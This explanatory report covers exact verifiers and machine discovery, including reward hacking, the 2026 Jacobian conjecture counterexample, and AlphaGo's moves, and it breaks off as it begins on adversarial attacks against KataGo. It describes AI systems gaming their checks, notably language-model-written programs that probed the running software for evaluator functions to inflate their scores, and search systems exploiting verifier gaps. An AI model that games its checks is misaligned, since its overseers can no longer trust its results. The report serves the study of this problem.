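# Exact verifiers and machine discovery in mathematics, games and programming

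## Optimizers, objectives and loopholes

An optimizer is any process that searches for things with a high score. Each thing it submits for scoring is a candidate, such as a sequence of moves in a game, a computer program, a geometric arrangement or a mathematical proof. A verifier is whatever decides whether a candidate passes or how well it scores. Over the past decade, optimizers have produced winning strategies in Go, record-breaking mathematical objects, faster algorithms and proofs of open problems, and many of these results surprised the people who had set up the search. Optimizers have also repeatedly produced unwelcome surprises, in which a program got a high score without doing the job. This report is about how far the verifier accounts for the difference between these outcomes, and in particular whether a surprising output has to be a real result when a program can check the objective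 exactly.

### Proposing, scoring and keeping

Most of the optimizers discussed here repeatedly propose candidates, score them, keep those that score well and build the next candidates from them.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe a kind of optimizer that imitates biological evolution. A program keeps a population of candidates, copies them with random changes, and lets those that score better on an automatic criterion, the fitness function, have more offspring. For a walking robot, the fitness function might be the distance the robot covers before it falls, and the program would then breed from the controllers that took it farthest.

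In reinforcement learning, a single learner, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, based on what happens. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's proposals are the actions it tries. It keeps changes to its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, that make well-rewarded actions more likely.

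The newest form of search uses language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The task is to find a graph on 50 points that has as many edges as possible but contains no triangle and no cycle of length four. The traditional approach starts from a random graph and adds or removes edges for as long as the score rises. The score is the number of edges minus a penalty for each forbidden shape. Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve searches among programs instead. A language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator runs each new program and scores the graph it produces. The high-scoring programs become the starting points for the next round. Calling a language model takes far more computation than adding an edge,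 but many good graphs can be described by short programs, so the search can often succeed with thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

In all three versions the score decides what survives. Two candidates with the same score are interchangeable for selection, however different they would look to a person. When a language model proposes the candidates, the user's intention can also shape what is proposed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, lists an evaluation function and a problem statement in ordinary language among the things a user supplies. The statement goes into the prompt and helps convey the user's goal to the model. The user's intention still affects selection only through the evaluation function.

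Optimizers also tend to find easy ways to a high score early. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often simpler than achieving what the measure stands for. In one of their examples, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution, on a broken sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which is much easier than sorting and passes the tests because nothing in the list is out of order.

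### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard description of this behaviour as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The specification is the condition or score as someone wrote it, not what they wanted. This behaviour is also called "reward hacking".

Their main example is a robotics experiment. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only the finished stack taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for the intermediate steps. One scheme gave 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for the stack. Grasping is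 awkward to measure directly, so they used the brick's height as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing people care about. They reasoned that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the arm's grip.

One version of the reward, tried during design, measured from the wrong point on the block. According to Krakovna and colleagues, it depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the block over, which put that face on top, and earned the reward without picking the block up.

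One suggested repair is a fuller specification, which would add that the block's top face must be above its bottom face and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. But the designer has to think of each requirement beforehand, and patches can fail too. Lehman and colleagues describe how a researcher named Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump. Krcah first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Scores rose almost tenfold, but the new creatures were long poles with a heavy head, and they tipped over so that the foot swung up into the air.

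Krakovna and colleagues point out that the flipped block is a good sign if the experiment is meant to test a learning algorithm, since the algorithm found a novel way to achieve exactly the specified objective, but useless if the aim is to stack bricks. They blame the specification, not the algorithm, and expect better algorithms to make the problem worse, because a strong optimizer can find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss. The problem also occurs after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests trained language models for it in eight settings, three of them coding tasks, where a model can exploit a flaw in the task it has been given.

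### One source for good and bad surprises

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the same ingenuity produces a desirable novel solution if the specification is right and a flipped block if it is wrong. Their example of a desirable solution is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a move that surprised Go experts and proved pivotal. They place the two kinds of solution on a spectrum according to how correct the specification is, but add that they have no objective way to tell them apart.

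That is a large concession, because the account explains a surprise only after somebody has decided which sort it was, and people usually find out that a specification was wrong by looking at the behaviour and disliking it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification, which is what the designer wants, from the design specification, which is what the designer wrote, and the revealed specification, which is what the system does. A mistake in the design specification shows up when the revealed specification departs from the ideal one, which exists only in the designer's head. A glance is enough to judge what a system has done with a Lego brick, but when it plays a move that no expert would have played, or produces a program that scores higher than any before it, the designer may not know what the right behaviour looks like.

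Formal definitions do not get around this. Write R for the true reward and R̃ for the proxy. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected return under R̃ can never lower the expected return under R. This turns out to be extremely demanding: if every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, it holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward tells an optimizer nothing. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a comparison with some ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for the proxy satisfies

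J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

where J(π, R) is the true reward that π earns. Both definitions make the idea precise, and both contain R. A designer who could compute R would seldom have needed the proxy.

Researchers still do much of the sorting of genuine programs from hacked ones by hand. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs for CloudCast, a cloud-scheduling task. When the researchers read the results, they found that some programs did not implement a scheduling algorithm. One searched the running software for functions whose names suggested a simulator or an evaluator, and tried to use them to test its options and pick the best. Genuine programs scored about 0.01 at most, while hacked ones typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This cutoff was reasonable given what they had seen,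 but it would also have discarded any real breakthrough that scored above it.

Krakovna returned to the problem with Dharna and colleagues six years after the Lego post. They write that optimization does not distinguish a brilliant insight from a clever loophole, and they look to independent replication, mathematical proof, experiment and expert scrutiny to tell the two apart. Proof differs from the other three because a program can check a suitably written proof without any judgement. A program can also check some other objectives this way, such as whether a graph contains a triangle. An exact check may therefore be the objective test that was missing in 2020.

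### What a verifier can get wrong

Checking a completed Sudoku means confirming that the printed clues are unchanged and that every row, column and three-by-three box in the nine-by-nine grid contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The mathematician Bonato (2018) uses the puzzle to illustrate problems whose answers are easy to check but can be hard to find. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this gap the asymmetry of verification and describes AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check that exploits it.

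A program that checks all 27 rows, columns and boxes of a Sudoku grid and compares the grid with the clues is an exact verifier. It accepts a candidate only if the candidate meets a precisely stated condition, and it uses no sampling, tolerance or judgement. A spot check of a few rows would not qualify, and neither would a trained model that grades answers, known as a learned judge.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a candidate that fails the stated condition, and complete if it accepts every candidate that meets it. The full scan is both. A shortcut that only checks whether each row, column and box adds up to 45 is complete, because every correct solution passes. But it is unsound, because a grid with a 5 in all 81 cells also passes. A candidate like this, which passes without meeting the condition, is called a false accept.

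The opposite fault, incompleteness, is also easy to produce. A checker that compares the grid with the publisher's answer key is sound if the key is right, but if the puzzle has two solutions, the checker rejects the one that is not in the key.

Unsoundness is the more serious fault for anyone who wants to trust the results of a search. An incomplete verifier rejects some good candidates, but an unsound one accepts bad ones, and an optimizer may well reach the grid of fives long before it reaches a solution. Georgiev and colleagues had this problem with AlphaEvolve. Some of their problems required a condition, such as positivity, to hold everywhere, and when the verifier tested only a discrete version of that condition, the system sometimes exploited the gap.

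A verifier is sound only relative to the condition as stated. Suppose the programmer forgets the clues and asks only for a correctly filled grid. The checker will then accept a solution copied from some other puzzle. Because that grid meets the written condition, this is specification gaming under a sound verifier, not a false accept. GenProg's empty list was another such case, and so was the Lego flip, since the bottom face of the simulated block really was high up.

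### Valid, new, valuable, understood

When people call a surprising output a discovery, they may mean any of four distinct things. Surprise is not one of them. Lehman and colleagues define a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience.

An output is valid if it meets the stated condition. Validity is the only one of the four that a sound verifier establishes just by accepting an output.

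A result is new if nobody had produced it before, so its novelty depends on the historical record as much as on the result itself. Georgiev and colleagues report that on 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. Even an expert's astonishment is a poor guide to novelty. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments in search of complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Dharna and colleagues record that Krenn had given the program two light sources, each able to produce three-dimensional entanglement, and thought 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions was the absolute limit. The program found a state with ten. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from an early 1990s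 experiment he hadn't known about, though its use for entanglement was new.

An output is valuable if people have some reason to want it. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that beat earlier designs by a factor of two and met the formal specifications of the problem. The system was valid and apparently new, but nobody could use it because one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

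In this sense, both ends of the 2020 spectrum are valid, though they differ in value. The flipped block met its written reward, and move 37 was part of a game that AlphaGo won under the rules. A verifier that checks only the written condition, however exactly, will pass both. It can separate good surprises from bad ones only where meeting that condition is what people want.

Finally, an output is understood if somebody can explain why it works. Georgiev and colleagues say that the programs AlphaEvolve evolves to search for a mathematical object are hard to interpret, although the object itself can still be studied. Krenn's ten-dimensional state passed the simulator's test days before anyone could explain how it arose. Once Krenn and his colleagues could explain it, they extended the idea to many other cases by hand. Further work on the program's results led them to a connection between quantum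 optics and graph theory, which they now use to design new experiments.

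## The argument that an exact check makes every accepted surprise a real result

The argument for trusting a surprising output that has passed an exact check is a short deduction from three premises, all of which are about the check rather than the optimizer.

1. Fit: the condition that the verifier checks is the one people want met.
2. Soundness: the verifier accepts a candidate only if the candidate meets that condition.
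3. Isolation: the optimizer can change the candidate, but not the verifier or the statement of the condition.

It follows that every accepted candidate is a real result, whatever produced it and however odd it looks.

Suppose the verifier accepts a candidate. Isolation guarantees that the verifier ran the check people wrote, against the condition they stated. Soundness guarantees that the candidate meets that condition, and fit guarantees that meeting it is what they wanted. None of these steps depends on how strange the candidate is, or on whether it came from a random search, a careful mathematician or a language model that often produces false claims.

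The argument needs the checker to be sound, but not complete. Soundness must hold for every candidate that anyone could submit, including ones nobody has thought of, so a checker that gives the right verdict on a thousand test cases may still be unsound. Isolation is a separate premise because some optimizers submit programs, and a program that runs on the same machine as its checker may be able to alter the checker. Soundness, isolation and fit have all failed in practice, and the flipped Lego brick is an example of a failure of fit.

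"Real" in the conclusion means only that a result is valid, so a real result may not be new, valuable or understood. Fit accounts for what people want only by assuming that they chose the right condition, and a correct answer to their question may still be of little use to anyone.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture was a famous open problem from 1939 until July 2026, when a counterexample appeared that is small enough to check on paper.

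The conjecture is about polynomial maps. Such a map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, computing each output from the inputs using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If the numbers are coordinates, the map moves points in space, as the mathematician Melissa Lee explains in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The question is when a second map can move every point back. Squaring has no such inverse, because it sends both 2 and −2 to 4, and no map can send 4 back to both.

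The Jacobian determinant tests whether a map has an inverse near a given point. It is the determinant of a square table of partial derivatives, the rates at which each output changes with each input, and it measures how much the map stretches or squeezes small regions near the point. If it isn't zero, the map sends different nearby points to different places and has a local inverse. For squaring, the determinant is just the derivative, 2x. This is zero at 0, and squaring has no inverse near 0 because x and −x have the same square.

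According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that is also polynomial. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog What's new, restates this in terms of local inverses. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero has to be constant, so the condition on the determinant means that the map has a local inverse around every point. The conjecture was that any such polynomial map also has a global inverse.

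Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller the general one in 1939. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture was false. The post gave a map in three variables that Alpöge had found with Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, entered the map in Isabelle. Isabelle is a proof assistant, which means software in which people write proofs so that a program can check every step. The map sends the point (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where

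A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

To refute the conjecture, this map needs a constant, non-zero determinant and two different points with the same image.

### Checking the counterexample

Ramos and colleagues wrote out all nine partial derivatives and had Isabelle multiply out the determinant. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. It is quicker by hand to treat x = 0 separately.

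At x = 0, the derivatives of C form the row (2, 0, 0), the row for B ends in (1, 0), and the row for A ends in 1. The determinant is therefore −(1 × 1 × 2) = −2, whatever the other entries are.

Everywhere else, let q = 1/x and r = y + 1/x. Substituting these gives

A = r² + qr − Cr³

B = 2q + 4r − 3Cr².

The map now has two stages, from (x, y, z) to (q, r, C) and from there to (A, B, C), and its determinant is the product of theirs. In the first stage, q depends only on x, and r only on x and y. The determinant is therefore the product of three rates of change: −1/x² for q with x, 1 for r with y, and −x³ for C with z. That product is x. In the second stage C stays as it is, and the determinant is

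r(4 − 6Cr) − 2(q + 2r − 3Cr²) = −2q = −2/x.

Multiplying x by −2/x gives −2, as required.

It remains to find points that share an image, and the Isabelle entry gives three.

| (x, y, z) | 1 + xy | 4 + 3xy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | 4 | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | −1/2 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
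| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | −1/2 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 12/8 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The map sends all three points to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send that point back to all three, so the map has no inverse, polynomial or otherwise, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It also fails in every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

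The three premises are easy to confirm here. Fit holds because the conjecture is a short, exact statement and a map like this one would refute it. Ramos and colleagues also used Isabelle to prove that the derivatives in their formal definition agree with those of ordinary calculus, so the formal statement matches the usual one. The check is sound because it consists of algebra and arithmetic with fractions, which people can repeat with unrelated tools. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does it in a few lines of the computer algebra system Mathematica. In Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls that by the next morning someone had checked the result in Lean, another proof assistant. Isolation holds because posting three formulas on social media cannot change Isabelle or the wording of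 the conjecture, which dates from 1939.

None of this requires trusting Claude. Anthropic later disclosed that the prompt had included encouragement, similar to the messages one of its staff used in work on the Riemann zeta function, which it says were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself". In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude answered that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. This was wrong, but the error had no bearing on the determinant. Ramos and colleagues used AI to help write the Isabelle proof, but Isabelle checked the final version.

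Long arguments are much harder to check by reading than the 2026 counterexample, which left very little to overlook. Even a careful expert can miss a gap in a long proof. In November 2004 the algebraist Mel Hochster announced that Carolyn Dean had proved the two-dimensional conjecture. In his message, forwarded by Agol (2004) in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, Hochster acknowledged at least five published incorrect proofs. He reported that about a hundred hours had been spent checking every detail of Dean's argument, and concluded that it was correct. The argument had a flaw, and a contributor to Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture* wrote in January 2006 that Dean was still trying to repair it.

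The calculation shows only that the map is a valid counterexample. People knew it was new because the problem had been open for 87 years, but they disagreed about its value. In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Abhishek Saha says this is probably the biggest conjecture that AI had played a significant role in resolving. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg thinks a single counterexample mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", and that the point of such a problem is to learn something from the answer. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." David Speyer followed with a geometric explanation on July 23, according to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026).

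### Why finding can be harder than checking

The map was hard to find even though the check is short. Monash Lens quotes a 2017 forum post which observed that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could write down a counterexample. The difficulty is getting both properties in the same map, since either is easy to get alone. Squaring one coordinate merges points, and the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere.

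Tao's blog *What's new* roughly estimates the odds of success for a brute-force search. If three polynomials have degree seven, their Jacobian determinant can have degree 18, and about 1,300 of its coefficients must vanish for it to be constant. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map. Someone checking a proposed map, however, needs to compute only one determinant.

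The standard example of this gap is factoring. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a correct answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI system can still be useful where checking its answers is much easier than producing them. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

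Wei turns the gap into a prediction called "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei calls a task verifiable to the extent that people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's reason is that neural networks learn most when they get many clear signals quickly. People can make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, for example.

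Verifier's law predicts what AI will manage to find, while the argument from the three premises is about whether to believe what it finds. For most training, a check that is right nearly all the time would be good enough, and Wei asks only for low noise. The argument needs a sound check, which never accepts a wrong answer. A task can therefore be verifiable enough for AI to become very good at it even if some of the accepted answers are wrong.

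### How far the gap extends

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general belief that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Wentworth thinks this intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check, so it supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than producing wherever checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a computer program that halts, or eventually stops. Writing such a program is trivial, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

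The example is correct, but someone who wants a program that halts doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can accept only programs that have no loops or recursive calls, or that come with a proof that they halt. This verifier is incomplete, because it rejects many programs that do halt, but it is sound, which is what the argument requires. Such a proof is a certificate, which is data that comes with a result and lets a simple program confirm it without repeating the search. The three points in the Jacobian example are also a certificate, because a checker that has them only needs to evaluate the map instead of searching for two points with the same image.

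Some claims, such as the claim that a program has no bugs, are much harder to certify. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike defends the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, using the example of a large program written by a language model. People are bad at finding all the bugs in such a program, but if a second model points to a suspected bug, they can confirm it far more easily than they could have found it. However, confirming bugs one at a time never shows that none are left, because that is a claim about everything the program might do.

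In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a large disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to Christiano's view that checking solutions is generally easy. If Christiano is right, people can safely delegate most kinds of work. The argument from an exact check does not depend on who is right, because it applies only where a sound verifier exists, but if Wentworth is right, it applies in fewer places.

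Even in mathematics, most problems cannot be settled by finding a single object that a program could check, such as a graph, a polynomial or the Jacobian map. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of open problems for testing AI published by the research group Epoch AI, that the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement.

They also point out that checking objects is one-sided. A verifier can confirm that a proposed object works, but if no such object exists, the search can never succeed. FrontierMath: Open Problems, an earlier benchmark that does ask for checkable objects, estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution.

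The two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture may be an example of this. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) describes it as still open in November 2026, and Monash Lens reports that computations have confirmed it for polynomials up to degree 100. A program could keep testing maps of higher degree, and if it found a counterexample, checking it might take no longer than in three dimensions. But if the conjecture is true, the program will never find one, and no amount of searching will prove the conjecture.

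Adamczewski and Bloom avoid both limits by making the candidate a proof. For each of their 68 problems, an AI system must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A proof is a finite text that a program can check line by line, even when the theorem covers infinitely many cases, and if the conjecture is false, the system can still solve the problem by disproving it. Exact checks can therefore cover far more of mathematics, but the answers are still hard to find. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the four other systems scored 0%. These results barely test Wei's law, which sets no budget and favours tasks with a graded score, while Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the scores may substantially understate the systems' mathematical ability, since a system can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in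 Lean.

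## What a won game of Go certifies

The rules of Go provide a verifier. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when one player resigns or both pass. If both pass, the players remove dead stones, those that could not have escaped capture, and count how much of the board each side holds. White also receives komi, a fixed number of points for moving second. Komi was 7.5 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), and the half point made a draw impossible.

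Once the dead stones are removed, counting takes no judgement, so a won game seems a good case for the argument from an exact check. But the rules check only whole games, so AlphaGo's win in the second game did not verify move 37, though people often say it did. Krakovna and colleagues placed that move at the good end of their spectrum.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A perfect player would use the optimal value function v\*(s), which is the result from position s if both sides play perfectly from there on. In principle one can compute it backwards from finished games, since the value of a position is the value of its best move. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. That makes roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, lines of play, so AlphaGo has to rely on estimates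 of v\*(s).

One source of estimates is the policy network, which takes a board position and gives a probability to every legal move. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between people on a Go server, and it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time. DeepMind then trained a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing during the game. This stronger copy played about 30 million games against itself, and DeepMind took one position from each to train a value network to predict the winner.

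A tree search combines the networks during a game. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that went through the move, P is the probability from the policy network trained on human games, and N is the number of visits so far. The bonus u favours moves a person might play and shrinks as visits accumulate. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network predicts the result, and a fast, crude policy plays both sides to the end of the game, which AlphaGo scores as +1 or −1. AlphaGo averages the two numbers and updates Q for every move on the path. When time is up, it plays the move with the most visits.

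Only the scoring of finished games is exact. The fast policy chose the human expert's move just 24.2% of the time, so an exact score for one of its games is weak evidence of the result strong players would reach from the same position. Averaging many such scores with the value network's predictions gives a much better but still inexact estimate.

### Moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on March 10, and won. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had traditionally avoided shoulder hits that far from the edge because they let the opponent take solid territory underneath. The move puzzled the commentators and, at first, Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers. After about ten seconds, Fan saw how it connected with the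 earlier play. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine, but that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, which measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. In the published design, a move with such a low prior probability P gets almost no bonus. If the version that played Lee worked the same way, the search can only have chosen move 37 because AlphaGo's own evaluations of the positions after it were high. The question is whether the win confirmed those evaluations.

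Observers explained AlphaGo's win in different ways. The Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk thought Lee had played safe and then lost through mistakes in overtime. The British Go Association reported that AlphaGo had outclassed Lee in the centre during the middle game, and quoted Lee as saying he never felt he was leading. According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident of victory from the midway point, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. The result is consistent with all these accounts, so it is not evidence for one over another.

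In game four, it was the human who played the astonishing move. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee then played move 78, a wedge between black stones in the centre, AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79, and Lee went on to win. Google gives the same 1-in-10,000 figure for this move. In the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude recalls Hassabis saying that AlphaGo had put the chance of the move even lower. A search that spends most of its simulations on likely replies would hardly have examined the wedge.

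Winning a game does not verify a strange move played in it. Lee's move 78, in the game he won, may have been a brilliant practical choice and still have depended on a bad reply. On the day of the game, another contributor to the forum, apetresc (2016), asked in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* whether the wedge works against the best resistance. If AlphaGo had replied one point away, Lee, who was White, might have had nothing better than a ko, a fight of repeated captures, which he would probably have lost.

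Game five makes it even harder to claim that a win certifies the winner's moves. AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake to Michael Redmond, the American commentator, who compared it to the error in game four. Google said it "could have been a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo won the game, but the win did not settle whether move 48 was a mistake.

### What the result leaves open

The result of game two establishes that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol on March 10, 2016. It did not depend on an exact count, because Lee resigned when he was a few points behind. All five games of the match ended in resignation. A resignation is as final as a count, but it rests on the player's judgement. The published version of AlphaGo resigned when it estimated its chance of winning at below 10%.

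Certifying that move 37 kept a forced win would take a winning answer to every reply Lee could have made, then to every reply after that. Silver and colleagues give rough figures of 250 legal choices per move and 150 moves for a whole game. Lee, as White, makes half of those moves, so the certificate would have to cover about 250⁷⁵, or 10¹⁸⁰, lines of play, of which the actual game is one. If Lee made a mistake late in the game, as Yoo believed, the result does not rule out that move 37 lost a winning position and Lee's mistake restored it.

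The result also doesn't show that move 37 caused the win. To establish that, we would need to know what would have happened if AlphaGo had played an ordinary move instead. AlphaGo won three other games in the match without move 37, so it might well have won this one without it too.

Results also depend on the opponent and the occasion. On October 5, 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui by 2.5 points in a formal game and lost to him in an informal one. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, received a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points, against KataGo, a much stronger open-source engine. Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about the match in *go lives*. In the first game KataGo played an odd third move, which Shin took as a sign that it was playing to exploit him. By Morse's account, he became too defensive, then too aggressive, and lost. He won the next two games. An odd move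 can help win a game by unsettling a person, whether or not it would work against perfect play.

Later engines give better evidence about move 37 than the win does, because they can compare the move with alternatives in the same position. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one more exchange first and then played the same move. This suggests that the move was good but slightly early.

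KataGo's evaluation is still an estimate, and KataGo learned in much the same way as AlphaGo. *Analyzing KataGo*, a thesis, tested it on endgames for which an exact solver can compute perfect play, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against the solver. KataGo can make mistakes even on a 7-by-7 board. KataGo Books, a collection of deeply searched openings, describes a line on that board that KataGo misjudges in live analysis, an error found only as the search for the book expanded. At move 37 of a full-sized game, most of the board is empty, and no solver exists that could check KataGo's evaluation.

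AlphaGo's games changed how people play. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman engines appeared, the professionals made better decisions and played previously unseen moves more often, and novelty became associated with better decisions. But the researchers graded the moves with an engine, so a professional who copied an engine would score better even where the engine was wrong. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) similarly uses KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to measure the tension in a position. The overall pattern stayed stable when the researchers varied the depth of KataGo's search tenfold, which shows that the measure is consistent but not that KataGo's predictions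 are right.

### Why a winning engine gives away points

A Go engine that is ahead sometimes plays slack moves, which give up points for no visible reason. This follows from a reward like AlphaGo's, which was +1 for any win, whether by half a point or by fifty.

Suppose that one move leads to a 20-point win with probability 0.95 and otherwise to a loss, while another leads to a half-point win with probability 0.99. The expected rewards are 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the program chooses the second move, giving up 19.5 points of margin for a slightly higher chance of winning. If both moves are almost certain to win, their rewards are nearly equal and the choice between them is close to arbitrary, so the program may give up points without improving its chance of winning.

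The final margin is a poor guide to how close a game was. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in the first of three games. Morse does not think Ke Jie could have won any of them.

The same indifference also causes bad play when the program is behind. When every move probably loses, the estimated winning chances are again almost equal, and the program may choose a move that works only if the opponent blunders. This may be why, as apetresc put it, AlphaGo "basically melted down" after Lee's wedge and threw away its remaining possibilities.

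One remedy is dynamic komi, which adjusts the compensation points during the game so that a program far ahead or behind still has a close contest. AlphaGo did not use it. KataGo's developers used a related method to train it on a Go problem where the goal is the best possible score. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that they set komi in each starting position to the value KataGo estimated to be fair. Losing a point could then turn a win into a loss, so rewarding wins also rewarded points. KataGo estimates the score as well as the winning chances, and Morse says this made it far more useful to people studying the game. AlphaGo's objective does not penalize slack moves, but a student who copied them would be learning to lose points.

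### Two ways to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

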